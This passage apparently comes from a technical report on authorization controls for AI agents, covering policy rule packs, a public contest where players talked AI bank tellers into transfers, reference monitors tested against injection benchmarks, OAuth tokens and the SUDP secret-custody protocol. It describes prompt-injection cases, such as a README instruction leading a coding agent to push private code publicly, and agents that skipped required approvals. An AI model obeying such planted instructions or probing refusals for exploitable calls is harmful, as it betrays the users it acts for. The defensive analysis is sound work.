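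A rule pack contains the conditions for one kind of action, typically three to eight of them. The rules can only compare numbers and test whether a value belongs to a fixed set. They can't loop or consult anything outside the request and the passport, so every evaluation finishes, in time proportional to the number of rules. The decision function is then

$$D(\text{passport}, \text{rule pack}, \text{tool call}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}, \text{escalate}\},$$

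where "escalate" means that a person has to decide.

Suppose a shop's support agent may refund up to 100 dollars, and a customer persuades it to refund 60. The agent's software pauses the tool call, and the function works through these steps.

1. It checks that the passport is genuine and still active. If not, it denies the refund.
2. It works out which permission a refund requires, looks for it in the passport and finds the matching rule pack. If either is missing, it denies the refund.
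3. It compares the passport's assurance level with the minimum for refunds, and denies the refund if the level is too low.
4. It applies the rules to the values in the call. Sixty dollars is within the limit, so the refund passes. A refund of 500 dollars, or a call with no amount in it, would fail here.
5. If the rules require a person's approval, it escalates.
6. Otherwise it allows the refund, and the tool runs.

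The function signs and timestamps a record of every outcome. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time. Local checks took longer, a median of 174 milliseconds, because each one had to start a separate program. Both delays are short compared with the time most tools take to run, and even shorter compared with the time a person takes to pick up a phone.

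None of these steps checks whether the customer bought anything. The function also evaluates each call separately, so it would allow another 60-dollar refund tomorrow. (Enforcing a limit on the total across many calls requires a record of what the agent has already spent, which this report covers later.) The first version of the specification defined the fifth step, escalation, but the reference software did not yet implement it, so developers who wanted a person's approval had to build that part themselves.

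### Five properties and one assumption

The specification claims five properties for this design. It is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same decision. It is complete, meaning that every tool call gets a decision. It fails closed, meaning that it refuses a call if the passport is missing, the operation is unknown or the request is malformed. The agent can't bypass it, and it leaves a signed record that an auditor can check.

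Determinism and failing closed follow fairly directly from the steps above, but neither guarantees a correct decision, since the rule itself may be wrong. Non-bypassability depends on the software that runs the agent, because the function can't force that software to call it. The specification therefore states only that if this software is uncompromised and always calls the function first, a tool call can't proceed without an "allow".

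The safety of that assumption depends on what the agent can access, as it does for the approval callbacks in common toolkits. The check is safest when it runs on a machine the agent can't alter and the tools won't run without the check's decision.

The check also depends on the tool's behaviour matching its description. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Calls to it would still pass every rule about the arguments. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", explicit descriptions of what a tool may read, send and change, which the checking program could compare with the policy. Somebody would have to keep these contracts up to date, and the check would miss any effect they left out.

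### A contest to rob an AI bank

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops OAP's main implementation. In March 2026 the company ran a five-day public contest in which people tried to talk AI bank tellers into transferring simulated money. The contest had five levels, each with its own teller and passport, and offered 5,000 dollars for beating the fifth. Over 1,151 sessions, the policy engine made 4,437 decisions, 54.5 per cent of them refusals.

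The company emphasizes the difference between the first level and the last. Attempts succeeded 74.6 per cent of the time under a permissive policy (788 attempts) and never under a restrictive one (879 attempts).

The restrictive policy, however, gave the teller no permissions and a transfer limit of zero. Uchibeke, in *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*, describes the level as "unwinnable by design" and defends it as a test of whether the boundary holds against inventive attackers. It does test that to some extent, because if 879 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/879, or 0.34 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Most players, though, attacked the model rather than the engine. In the comments on the contest's CTFtime listing (2026), one player reported tampering with message formats and with the page in the browser without changing the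 server's answer.

The zero does not show that written rules can protect an agent while it does useful work, because this teller had no useful work to do. Removing its transfer tool would have protected the money equally well. The 74.6 per cent measures how often strangers could persuade the model to pay, not a failure of the rules. The first level's passport allowed payments of up to 50,000 dollars to anyone, and only the teller's instructions told it to be careful. The strangers' success in persuading the model is a good reason to want a check outside it.

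The three levels in between, where a teller could make some payments but not others, are more informative. In *1,149 Humans Tried to Social-Engineer Our AI Banker*, Uchibeke gives results for all five levels, based on a slightly earlier count.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Attempts | Succeeded | Decisions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any recipient, up to 50,000 dollars | 788 | 74.6% | 586 | 1% |
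| 2 | Three recipients, up to 2,500 dollars | 916 | 15.4% | 416 | 66% |
| 3 | One recipient, up to 500 dollars | 572 | 18.0% | 127 | 19% |
| 4 | The right recipient, with an audit code | 1,371 | 87.2% | 1,397 | 15% |
| 5 | Nothing | 877 | 0.0% | 1,909 | 100% |

Success fell sharply between the first level and the second, where the passport limited the teller to three recipients. This drop is the contest's best evidence that an ordinary rule helps, but the rule may not explain all of it. The tellers also had different characters and instructions. A player complained on CTFtime that the recipients' addresses for levels 2 to 4 became available only days after the start. Uchibeke replied that the organisers had added hints and nothing consequential. If the player was right, some attempts at those levels failed because success was not yet possible.

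The fourth level had the most elaborate rule of the five, and players had their highest success rate on it. A transfer needed an audit code, but the engine checked only the code's format, which players learned from the teller itself. Uchibeke argues that the defence didn't fail, since every successful transfer satisfied the policy. The engine did apply the rule it had, but the rule was poor. It specified no issuer for the codes, so the engine accepted any code in the right format without checking whether it came from an auditor.

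The overall refusal rate of 54.5 per cent is not very informative either, because level 5 accounted for most of the refusals. According to Uchibeke's *APort Vault CTF*, the engine refused all 1,911 requests at that level, out of 2,419 refusals in the whole contest. On levels 2 to 4 it refused about a quarter of requests. (Uchibeke's later analysis gives approximate refusal rates that rise with each level, reaching 70 per cent at level 4. But it counts only 879 decisions at level 5, so the table above is more likely to be right.) In the later analysis, Uchibeke acknowledges that the contest left a wide gap untested between levels 4 and 5, which is where an agent that has to make some payments every day would fall.

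### Rules that depend on what happened before

Some rules depend on what happened before a tool call. The joinery might allow a payment to a new account only if the owner has approved the account, or forbid emails to outsiders once an agent has read the payroll. A checking program needs that history to apply either rule, and if several agents share the work, no single agent's history is enough.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, built a system called PCAS for rules of this kind. It adds a reference monitor to an existing agent and keeps a graph $G$ of everything that happens, with a node for each message, tool call and result, and an arrow from each event to those that depended on it. When an agent proposes action $a$, the monitor collects every event from which a chain of arrows leads to $a$. This set, with its arrows, is the action's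 backward slice, and the policy $P$ decides from the action and its slice together:

$$P(a, \text{slice}(a, G)) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}.$$

Suppose the joinery's email agent reads a forged message about new bank details and passes the account number to the payment agent. The payment agent's own log shows an instruction from the email agent. In the graph, arrows run from the forged message through the email agent's report to the proposed payment, so a rule against payments that depend on unverified email can stop the payment.

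The policies are written in a variant of Datalog, a logic language that can define such chains of dependence with two short rules. An event depends on another if an arrow links them directly, and if A depends on B and B depends on C, then A depends on C. An action can run only if at least one rule allows it and none forbids it. Rules can also include a message for the agent, so that a refusal comes with a reason and a suggestion about what to do first.

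The paper's best-known figures, a rise from 48 to 93 per cent with PCAS, are described as policy compliance but are success rates on six selected customer service tasks, with 90 runs in each condition. In the runs without PCAS, the company's policy appeared only in the model's instructions. None of the six failures with PCAS was a policy violation, because the monitor refused any action that would break the written policy. That result follows from the design, as the zero did in the contest. But the experiment also measured whether the agents finished their work, and they mostly did.

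The six selected tasks make the improvement look larger than it usually is. A later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, reports tests of three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. With the monitor, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. In most combinations of task and model, the monitor never refused an action, so it had no opportunity to improve the result. Success rose by 31 percentage points among the airline combinations in which it refused at least one action.

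Written rules can also interfere with an agent's work. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that Shi and colleagues used. Every agent in the comparison also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| No consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text | 33.2% | 0.6% |
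| Consequential actions only if the user asked for them and the details come from an acceptable source | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The stricter policy is easy to state, but it blocks most of the agent's work because an agent that reads email has nearly always read untrusted text. Under the more discriminating policy, the agent completes almost twice as many tasks with about the same protection, but it still loses a quarter of the work it would otherwise have done. Writing that policy also required deciding which sources were acceptable for each kind of detail. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their customer service rules with help from Claude Code and checked them by hand. If they had mistranslated a sentence of the airline's policy, the monitor would have enforced the mistake in every run.

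### When nobody knows the agent's path

One objection to written rules is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need to do, because it changes its plan as it searches and reads. An article on HackerNoon argues that permissions assigned ahead of time therefore suit agents poorly, and that authorization has to happen at every step of the agent's loop.

The objection is a good one against deciding once, at the start. It is weaker against writing the rules at the start, since a rule doesn't have to anticipate the path. If $A(a_i)$ is the set of permissions that step $a_i$ requires, and $G$ now stands for the permissions available under the grant, then

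$$A(a_i) \subseteq G \text{ for every step } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \bigcup_i A(a_i) \subseteq G.$$

A program that checks each step therefore keeps the agent within its grant, whatever path it takes. The article's demonstration does this by adding an enforcement point to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Just before each tool runs, the enforcement point consults policies written beforehand in a language called Cedar.

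Checking each action separately can still leave a job half done. Suppose the joinery's agent tries to replace a late timber order. It is allowed to cancel the old order and does so, then finds that it may not place the new one. Both decisions were correct, but the firm is left without timber. This problem is a practical reason, besides intrusiveness, for an agent to meet Zhou and Zhang's condition from the first section and look for a plan $\pi$ with $A(\pi) \subseteq G$ before it starts. When several adequate plans meet the condition, Zhou and Zhang suggest weighing the access and disclosure each one involves against its cost and the trouble it causes the user. The principal may have to choose when no plan is clearly the least intrusive, for example when one reads sensitive files on the firm's machine and another sends less sensitive data to an outside service.

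But an agent often can't work out what a plan requires until it has looked around. Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorization for this. The agent first gets a small grant $G_0$ that covers exploration, such as searching the mailbox for invoices and reading the supplier register. It uses what it learns to choose a plan, and then asks for whatever the plan needs beyond the first grant:

$$A(\pi) \setminus G_0.$$

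For the timber invoice, this is permission to pay 4,200 euros to account 0071. If nothing is left over, the agent doesn't need to ask.

Staging works well when an agent can do harm by acting but not by looking. It is less useful when looking is the sensitive part, because an agent that may read a whole mailbox to plan its work already has the permission that matters most. Reading the mailbox also exposes the agent to any forged messages in it, which may influence its plan. Its request for the second stage therefore deserves no more trust than any other request to widen a grant.

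### What an agent does with a refusal

In the OpenClaw demonstration, the run continues after a refusal. The agent receives the reason, and sometimes a hint about what would be allowed, as another result to consider. It can then choose a safer route, ask for approval or give up.

HackerNoon gives a demonstration without measurements, but Palumbo and colleagues tested the same idea on a group of agents that look up drug labels to assess side effects. The policy required each agent to get a supervisor's approval before its first lookup. Without the monitor, the agents complied in none of 15 runs and made 40 unauthorized lookups. With it, they complied in all 15. The monitor refused 40 lookups, and after a refusal the agent requested approval and tried again. The agents had skipped a step rather than tried to evade the policy, so a refusal that named the step was enough to correct them. The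 monitor increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, and the final answers were correct in every run with or without it.

An agent under an attacker's influence could use the same information to search for a call that the rules permit and the attacker finds useful. One advantage of fixed rules over a model that approves actions is that repeating a refused call gains the agent nothing. Players at the contest's fourth level still found permitted, useful calls in nearly nine out of ten attempts. Uchibeke would like players in the next contest to learn more about why the engine refused them, within limits that keep the policy hidden. Designers of refusal messages for real payment agents must also choose how much to reveal. "You need the owner's approval" helps an honest agent and gives little away, because the agent can't supply the approval itself, but an attacker who reads "The limit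 is 2,500 dollars" learns how much to ask for.

### Proposal, decision and execution

In the refund example, the tool ran as soon as the function allowed it. When the owner has to decide, minutes or hours may pass between the agent's proposal and the payment, and the order, the rules or the facts may change before the payment is made. Wu and colleagues, from a security company in Chengdu, separate the stages so that an early approval doesn't automatically trigger the payment.

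| Stage | At the joinery | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A complete order to pay 4,200 euros to account 0071 | Only what the agent wants to do |
| Decision | "Allow", with the reasoning that led to it | That the rules permit this order on the stated facts |
| Release contract | A record of the order, the decision, the versions of the rules, the evidence and a time window | The conditions for release, but no right to pay |
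| Grant | A single-use right to make this payment | That the payment may go ahead if the conditions still hold |
| Redemption | A final check, after which the payment goes out and the grant is spent | That somebody used the grant, not that the money arrived |

The proposal has to be complete. "Pay the timber merchant" can't be checked against the rules until it includes an account and an amount. If either changes later, it is a new proposal and needs its own decision.

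Keeping the decision separate from the grant prevents the common mistake of treating a record of a decision as permission to act. If the payment tool accepted a log entry that reads "allowed" as authority, anyone who could copy the entry could make a payment. In this design, the tool accepts only a grant, and each grant works once.

At redemption, the system checks everything again. The rules must be the same versions as before, and the evidence must be unchanged and still valid. The check, the use of the grant and the payment must happen as one indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them. This may be too strict for everyday use, because if the bookkeeper tightens even an unrelated rule while the owner is reading the request, the system has to decide again.

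The rules can require evidence for an action, such as an entry in the supplier register. The system classifies each piece of evidence as valid, unknown, missing, expired or conflicting, and only valid evidence meets the requirement. If the register is offline, a payment that requires this entry has to wait.

Wu and colleagues also use two layers of policy, a root policy $K$ and an operational policy $P$, and both have to allow an action. For any given request, evidence and time, this ensures that

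$$\text{Allow}(K, P) \subseteq \text{Allow}(K, \varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty operational policy. The operational layer can therefore only take permissions away. The owner could set a root rule that payments go only to registered accounts, and the bookkeeper could add a lower limit for new suppliers but couldn't make an exception to the owner's rule. Progent's order of priority works differently, as an explicit permission at the top overrides a prohibition further down. Requiring both layers to agree suits cases where either party has a right to object, at the price of more refusals.

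The software that accompanies the paper covers one kind of bank transfer. It gave the specified result in 34 prepared cases and 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant led to exactly one payment. These tests ran on a small program that kept its records in memory. Wu and colleagues claim only that the tests show the specified part of the design works, not that a bank could rely on it.

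They also say that the design relies on others to ensure that the request reflects what the owner wanted, that the evidence is true, and that the payment service carries out the order faithfully. Most importantly, the design can't ensure that every payment passes through it. If the joinery's agent still has the firm's bank key among its stored credentials, it can send an order straight to the bank, without a decision or a grant.

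## Credentials, and acting without holding them

The bank would pay such an order because it checks only the key and takes no part in the firm's rules and approvals. A permission has to get from the issuer to the enforcement point in a form that can be checked there, and it matters a lot who holds the permission on the way.

### Bearer tokens

OAuth lets people give a program access to an account without giving it their password. Suppose a business owner wants an accounting program to read the firm's bank records. The program asks for the owner's agreement, presents proof of it to an authorization server and receives an access token, which it sends to the bank with every request. Unlike a password, the token can expire after an hour and cover only part of the account.

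*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies the basic kind of credential, the bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. The holder doesn't have to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so the bank can't tell the accounting program from a thief with a copy of the token.

The specification requires encrypted connections and discourages putting tokens in web addresses, which often end up in logs. These precautions protect the token from outsiders but assume that the program holding it will use it properly. That assumption is fair for an accounting program, whose code does much the same thing every day, but less so for an agent, whose next step depends on what it has just read.

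### A coding agent with a GitHub token

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) begins with a coding agent that holds a GitHub token. A developer has asked the agent to fix a bug in a private project. The agent opens a software library's README, where somebody has planted an instruction to push code to a public repository. If the agent follows the instruction, GitHub accepts the push because the token is valid.

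The token gives the agent more access than the task needs, and for longer. The bug fix requires one push to one repository, but GitHub's broadest code scope covers every repository the developer can write to. GitHub also offers tokens limited to chosen repositories, which would have stopped the push to the public repository but not a harmful push to the private one.

The fix might take ten minutes, but the sample token in Jones and Hardt's specification lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. If a manipulated agent leaks these tokens, whoever receives them can keep using the account after the developer has closed the session and deleted the README. Yu and colleagues use the term "authorization by exposure" for developers' practice of giving an agent a reusable secret so that it can act.

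Yu and colleagues also cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The audit found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them, about 3 per cent. This figure includes every skill with such a leak, whether or not anyone used it to steal credentials.

### What the OAuth extensions add

Scopes, which are short labels such as `email` or `profile`, are the simplest way to limit what a token allows. Each authorization server defines its own labels. According to the specification, they are not meant to be shown to users, so the owner approves a service's description of the label instead.

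Scopes are too coarse for many tasks. As a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, IETF (2022), explains, they can express read access to someone's profile but not a transfer of 45 euros to Merchant A. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, add a field called `authorization_details` for this purpose. For the timber invoice, a simplified version might contain:

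```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "amount": "4200.00 EUR",
  "creditor_account": "0071"
}
```

The authorization server can show the owner these details and issue a token for one named action on one resource. If a forged email has put the wrong account in the request, the owner has a chance to notice. Once the owner approves the right account, the agent can't use the token to pay another, as long as the bank checks the details.

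The agent still writes the request and still receives the resulting token. The bank determines whether the token can be used again before it expires. A newer proposal, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), lets a service that refuses a request return the exact details the client needs to add to its next one. This suits agents, which often discover what they need as they go. It also lets the service influence some of what the agent asks for, so a dishonest service could ask for more than the task requires. Someone entitled to approve the added details still has to read them.

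Sender-constrained tokens protect against theft. The server ties the token to the client's key pair, and the client has to sign with the private key, so a copied token is useless by itself. An agent acting on the README's instructions can use both the token and the key, so it can still push the code. If the private key is in a chip or a separate program, the agent can get signatures during the session but can't give the key away, so the attack at least ends with the session.

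Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, object that a key proves only possession, not who is operating the agent or whether someone has replaced its code. Their system checks the operator's biometrics and produces a cryptographic proof that the agent is running the code registered to that owner. This would expose a substituted program, but it wouldn't detect the instruction planted in the README, because an agent that has read it still has the right owner and code.

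Another extension, Token Exchange, which became a standard in 2020, can record two identities in one token. The agent's software sends the authorization server a token for the developer and a token for itself, and receives a new one that names the developer as the subject and the agent as the party acting. GitHub could then apply stricter rules to agents, and its log would show which pushes were the agent's. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the developer and the service can't detect that an agent was involved. In both cases, the agent can use the new token until it expires.

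### Whose agent is it?

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect so that services can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it acts for, and what that person has allowed it to do. They call this authenticated delegation. The user issues a signed credential that identifies the agent and the user, describes the agent's properties, and lists its permissions and their limits.

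In one of their examples, which involves no attacker or forbidden act, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as a doctor. The patient's records include a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text. It produces a diagnosis with a standard warning that it did not use all the information, and the doctor overlooks the warning. If the credential had listed the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

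In another example, an agent books a flight. South and colleagues would have the user authorize the agent at a booking service that already stores the card and enforces a spending limit, rather than paste the card number into the agent's context and tell it to stay within a budget. The agent then holds a credential with a spending limit, but not the card number.

Yu and colleagues classify authenticated delegation as a scheme that leaves reusable authority with the agent. This fits their definition, since an agent could make several bookings with the same credential. But a ceiling of 300 euros would also limit what a thief could spend. South and colleagues mainly wanted to establish who is accountable for an agent and what it may do, not to keep secrets from it.

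NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) similarly argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. If employees share their passwords with agents, the employer can't establish who did what. The post recommends short-lived, narrow tokens that work at only one service, and presents sender-constrained tokens and Rich Authorization Requests as useful existing standards. It also warns that agents can ask users for their passwords through a feature for requesting extra information.

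This is advice, and NIST is still working out the details. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The planned project will begin with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page uses where the earlier paper had "AI".)

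A separate identity would have made the push to the public repository easier to trace. It wouldn't have prevented the push, because the credential correctly identified the agent. Several readers raised this objection under NIST's post.

### SUDP: propose, grant, redeem

In the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP), Yu and colleagues instead keep the secret away from the agent altogether. They define reusable authority as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service by holding a secret the service accepts or anything derived from one. An agent should be able to cause an operation the user has approved without ever gaining this authority.

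The protocol has three roles. The requester, usually an agent, proposes an operation. The authorizer, usually a person with a passkey, decides whether it may go ahead. The custodian keeps the secrets and uses them for approved operations. A service such as GitHub needs no changes because it receives an ordinary request with an ordinary token.

During setup, the custodian encrypts its collection of secrets $M$ with a key $K$. It then encrypts $K$ with a second key $W$, which only the authorizer's passkey can produce:

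$$C = \text{Enc}_K(M), \qquad [K] = \text{Wrap}_W(K).$$

The custodian stores $C$ and $[K]$ and keeps no readable copy of either key. A push to GitHub then has three stages.

1. **Propose.** The agent makes the same call as it would without the protocol, but with a reference in place of the token. Software outside the agent converts the call into a standard description of the operation. The custodian adds a one-time value and sends both to the developer's device.
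2. **Grant.** The device displays the operation. If the developer approves, a single use of the passkey signs the operation together with the one-time value and also produces $W$. The device sends the signature and $W$ to the custodian over an encrypted channel.
3. **Redeem.** The custodian cancels the one-time value, checks the time limit and the signature, and uses $W$ to recover $K$ and then the token. It makes the push and returns only the result to the agent.

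The description of an operation has three parts, $o = (\text{act}, \text{bind}, \text{valid})$. $\text{Act}$ specifies what to do, with which secret and within what limits. $\text{Bind}$ specifies who may redeem the approval and, if a secret has to move elsewhere, who may receive it. $\text{Valid}$ specifies an expiry time and the number of permitted uses. In SUDP, "grant" has a narrower meaning than it has had so far, namely the signed message that carries the developer's approval and $W$.

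One use of the passkey both signs the approval and releases the key $W$, so the custodian can't open its store until somebody has approved something. In an ordinary password vault, a fault in the software that checks permission could release a secret without approval. Here, software with the same fault couldn't do so because it would lack $W$.

In the README case, the agent could still propose the push to the public repository. The developer would see a destination unrelated to the bug and could refuse. If the developer approved it anyway, the custodian would make the push.

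### Seven properties

Yu and colleagues define seven security properties and assess the protocol against each.

| Property | What it requires | For the GitHub token |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation traces back to a decision by the authorizer | The developer's passkey signed an approval that covers each push |
| Operation binding | An approval works only for the operation it describes | An approved push can't go to another repository |
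| Use boundedness | No use exceeds the approved number or time limit | One approval for one push allows one push |
| Confidentiality if the requester is compromised | Control of the agent exposes no usable secret | The README's author can't obtain the token |
| Confidentiality if storage is breached | The custodian's stored data exposes no secret | A stolen disk contains only an encrypted token |
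| Confidentiality if working memory is compromised | The custodian's memory exposes no secret while it works | An intruder on the custodian's machine can't read the token |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period gives no access in another | A stolen token stops working once the developer replaces it |

By the paper's definition, a scheme solves the basic problem if it has the first four properties even when an attacker controls both the agent and the network. The other three properties deal with attacks on the custodian. SUDP can't protect working memory by itself, because the custodian has to decrypt a secret to use it. That property requires hardware with an area of the processor that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine.

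Yu and colleagues count the other six as satisfied without special hardware, though rotation is conditional. The protocol replaces its own encryption keys whenever the stored secrets change, but this doesn't invalidate a stolen GitHub token, which someone has to replace and GitHub has to revoke.

The proofs also assume that the description includes every detail that matters, that the developer's device displays it faithfully, and that nothing else affects what the custodian does. Yu and colleagues wrote the proofs by hand and left computer-checked analysis to future work. Kodathala and colleagues, by contrast, used a program to check their model of the step-up gateway.

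SUDP's designers also rate ten alternatives, including plain bearer tokens. Secret stores and credential proxies tend to keep the token away from the agent, but don't tie its use to a user's approval of a specific operation. Delegation schemes, including that of South and colleagues, record who authorized an agent and for what, but leave the agent with a reusable credential. SUDP does best, as one would expect since its designers wrote the criteria, and they say the ratings are not a general ranking.

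Under their definition, an agent holding a single-use credential doesn't have reusable authority, because it can cause only one operation. It still fails the fourth property, which doesn't allow the agent to hold any material that a service accepts. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that issues such a credential after checking the agent's authority against an organisation's own records. If the credential only permits a payment of 4,200 euros to a fixed account, the fourth property adds little. It matters more if the credential leaves the account or the amount open.

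### What a custodian costs

The user has to trust the custodian, because it decrypts the whole collection of secrets each time it needs one. If the joinery's owner approves a harmless mailbox search, the bank key is also briefly readable in the custodian's memory. An intruder at that moment could take both the mailbox credential and the bank key. Keeping the bank key in a separate store with its own custodian would reduce this risk.

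The custodian must also be outside the agent's reach, which is hard to ensure on a computer where the agent has a command line. A custodian can't protect a token that someone has also left in a configuration file. Adopting the protocol safely would mean replacing every secret the agent might already have seen.

A service's reply can also expose a credential to the agent. The custodian never includes its stored secrets in a result, but if the agent asks GitHub for a new access token and the developer approves, the reply will contain that token. Yu and colleagues leave it to the approval's scope to control what such replies contain. If the approval screen shows only "create token", the developer has to work out who will receive it.

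The authorizer has to be available, since there is no $W$ without the passkey. If the joinery's owner is on a flight, the payment waits. If the owner loses every registered passkey, the protocol can't recover the secrets. A master key on the server would solve the problem but give up the protection against storage breaches. The passkey must also support an extension for deriving encryption keys.

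Routing a call through the custodian adds negligible computing time. In the reference implementation, such a call took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call with a bearer token. The test simulated the passkey in software and left out the time a person needs to read and decide, which is nearly all of the delay in practice.

To reduce waiting, the authorizer can sign a standing permission that allows unlimited uses until it expires. Yu and colleagues suggest this for low-risk, repetitive work such as reading an inbox. The agent can then trigger the same kind of operation repeatedly without a new decision. The claim that the agent never gains reusable authority remains true only in the sense that it holds nothing the service would accept and must go through the custodian each time. A planted instruction could still make the agent read every message the permission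 covers.

A standing permission also weakens the custodian's protection. To serve later calls without the passkey, the custodian has to keep $W$ until the permission expires. An attacker who can read its memory then has days to find the key, instead of the moment it takes to make one call.

### When "send the summary to Alice" becomes "send mail"

A permission can lose its limits before it reaches the enforcement point, even without an attack. Zhou and Zhang return to the agent that is allowed to send an approved summary, $S$, to Alice at a partner company. Every component except the credential issuer does its job correctly.

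| Stage | Operation | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's grant | Send | Alice | $S$ |
| The written policy | Send | Alice | $S$ |
| The credential | Send mail | Not stated | Not stated |
| The mail service's check | Send mail | Anyone | Anything |

The written policy matches what the user wanted. The system then turns it into a token that permits sending any mail, perhaps because the mail service offers no narrower scope. When the agent tries to email Bob, the service confirms that the token is genuine and covers sending mail, then delivers the message. Checking the token more carefully wouldn't help, because it no longer specifies the recipient or the content.

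Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system breaks. Every effect that the controls allow must lie within the approved policy:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, and $M(P)$ is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. (This $M$ is unrelated to the collection of secrets in SUDP.) $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is everything those controls would allow, and $[\![P]\!]$ is everything the policy permits. The mapping $\alpha$ translates technical events, such as a message to a particular server, into the policy's terms so the two sets can be compared.

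In the example, the policy permits one thing and the token permits a great many:

$$[\![P]\!] = \{(\text{send}, \text{Alice}, S)\}, \qquad \alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) = \{(\text{send}, r, c) : \text{any recipient } r, \text{ any content } c\}.$$

The second set contains $(\text{send}, \text{Bob}, S)$ and the first doesn't, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent only ever writes to Alice, because it depends on what the controls allow, not what the agent chooses to do. A tester who only observed the agent's behaviour would find nothing wrong, and the user would be relying on the agent's judgement without knowing it.

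Controls that blocked all email would satisfy the condition, but Alice would never get her summary.

The system's designers can fix the example in two places. The mail service could enforce the recipient and content itself if it accepted a detailed request like the one for the timber payment. Otherwise, something must enforce them before the request reaches the service, such as a custodian that holds the general mail token and uses it only to send $S$ to Alice. The token would be as broad as before, but $M(P)$ includes the custodian's checks as well as the credential. If the agent had no other way to send mail, the controls together would allow only what the policy permits.

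Whether they do depends on $\alpha$, which somebody has to build. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that links an action such as making a purchase to the web requests that carry it out. A program can check the condition if the policy language is simple enough, the mapping includes every possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. It is hardest to be sure that the mapping is complete. If "Alice" is an address that forwards to her whole team of twelve, a mapping based only on the address will record one recipient instead of twelve.

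SUDP has the same problem when it converts a call into a description for the user to approve. If the description of an email leaves out the BCC field, the user may see and approve only an email to Alice. The signature is still valid, so the custodian also sends the summary to Bob.

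## Tying an approval to the exact action

Bob received the summary because the user signed a description that left him out. A signature protects only the details it covers, so an approval has to cover every important detail of the operation. European payment law includes a limited version of this requirement.

### Dynamic linking

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets technical rules for how banks and other payment services confirm that a customer wants a payment. Article 5 requires dynamic linking, which means the payment service must tell the customer the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, and accept the code only for the amount and payee the customer agreed to. The same rule appears in the UK's *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. Kodathala and colleagues point out that changing either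 the amount or the payee invalidates the code. If malicious software swaps the account number after the customer has agreed, the code will not authorize the altered payment.

The regulation's introduction, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), allows the "code" to be a one-time password, a digital signature or another cryptographic proof, so it doesn't have to be a number that somebody types. The European Banking Authority, or EBA, adds that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

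Batch payments are harder. A firm might pay a thousand suppliers from one file, and someone asked the EBA how one code could cover all the payments. The regulation requires the code to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this would let someone move 4,000 euros from one supplier's line to another's without invalidating the code, because neither the total nor the list of payees would change. If the code were computed from the whole file, it would no longer match after such a change.

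### From payments to any operation

The amount and the payee cover most of what can go wrong with a payment, but agents do many other things. An email has no amount, and the harm may come from a hidden recipient or an attachment. Kodathala and colleagues therefore want an approval to cover the complete operation. This property is effect binding: an approval is valid only for the exact operation that the approver agreed to. If $\Delta'$ is the description of an operation that runs under approval $a$, then

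$$H(\Delta') = h_a,$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and $h_a$ is the fingerprint that the approver signed. Changing one digit of the text gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, gives the example of an employee who uses a face scan to approve an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The scan still shows that the right person was present, but she never agreed to the new quantity or address.

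Tsipursky would cancel an approval when the order changes "materially". A hash changes with any edit, material or not, so with effect binding, correcting a typing error in the payment reference also cancels the approval. This is annoying but safe. The alternative is to decide beforehand which details may vary and by how much, and to include those limits in what the approver signs.

### A payment through the step-up gateway

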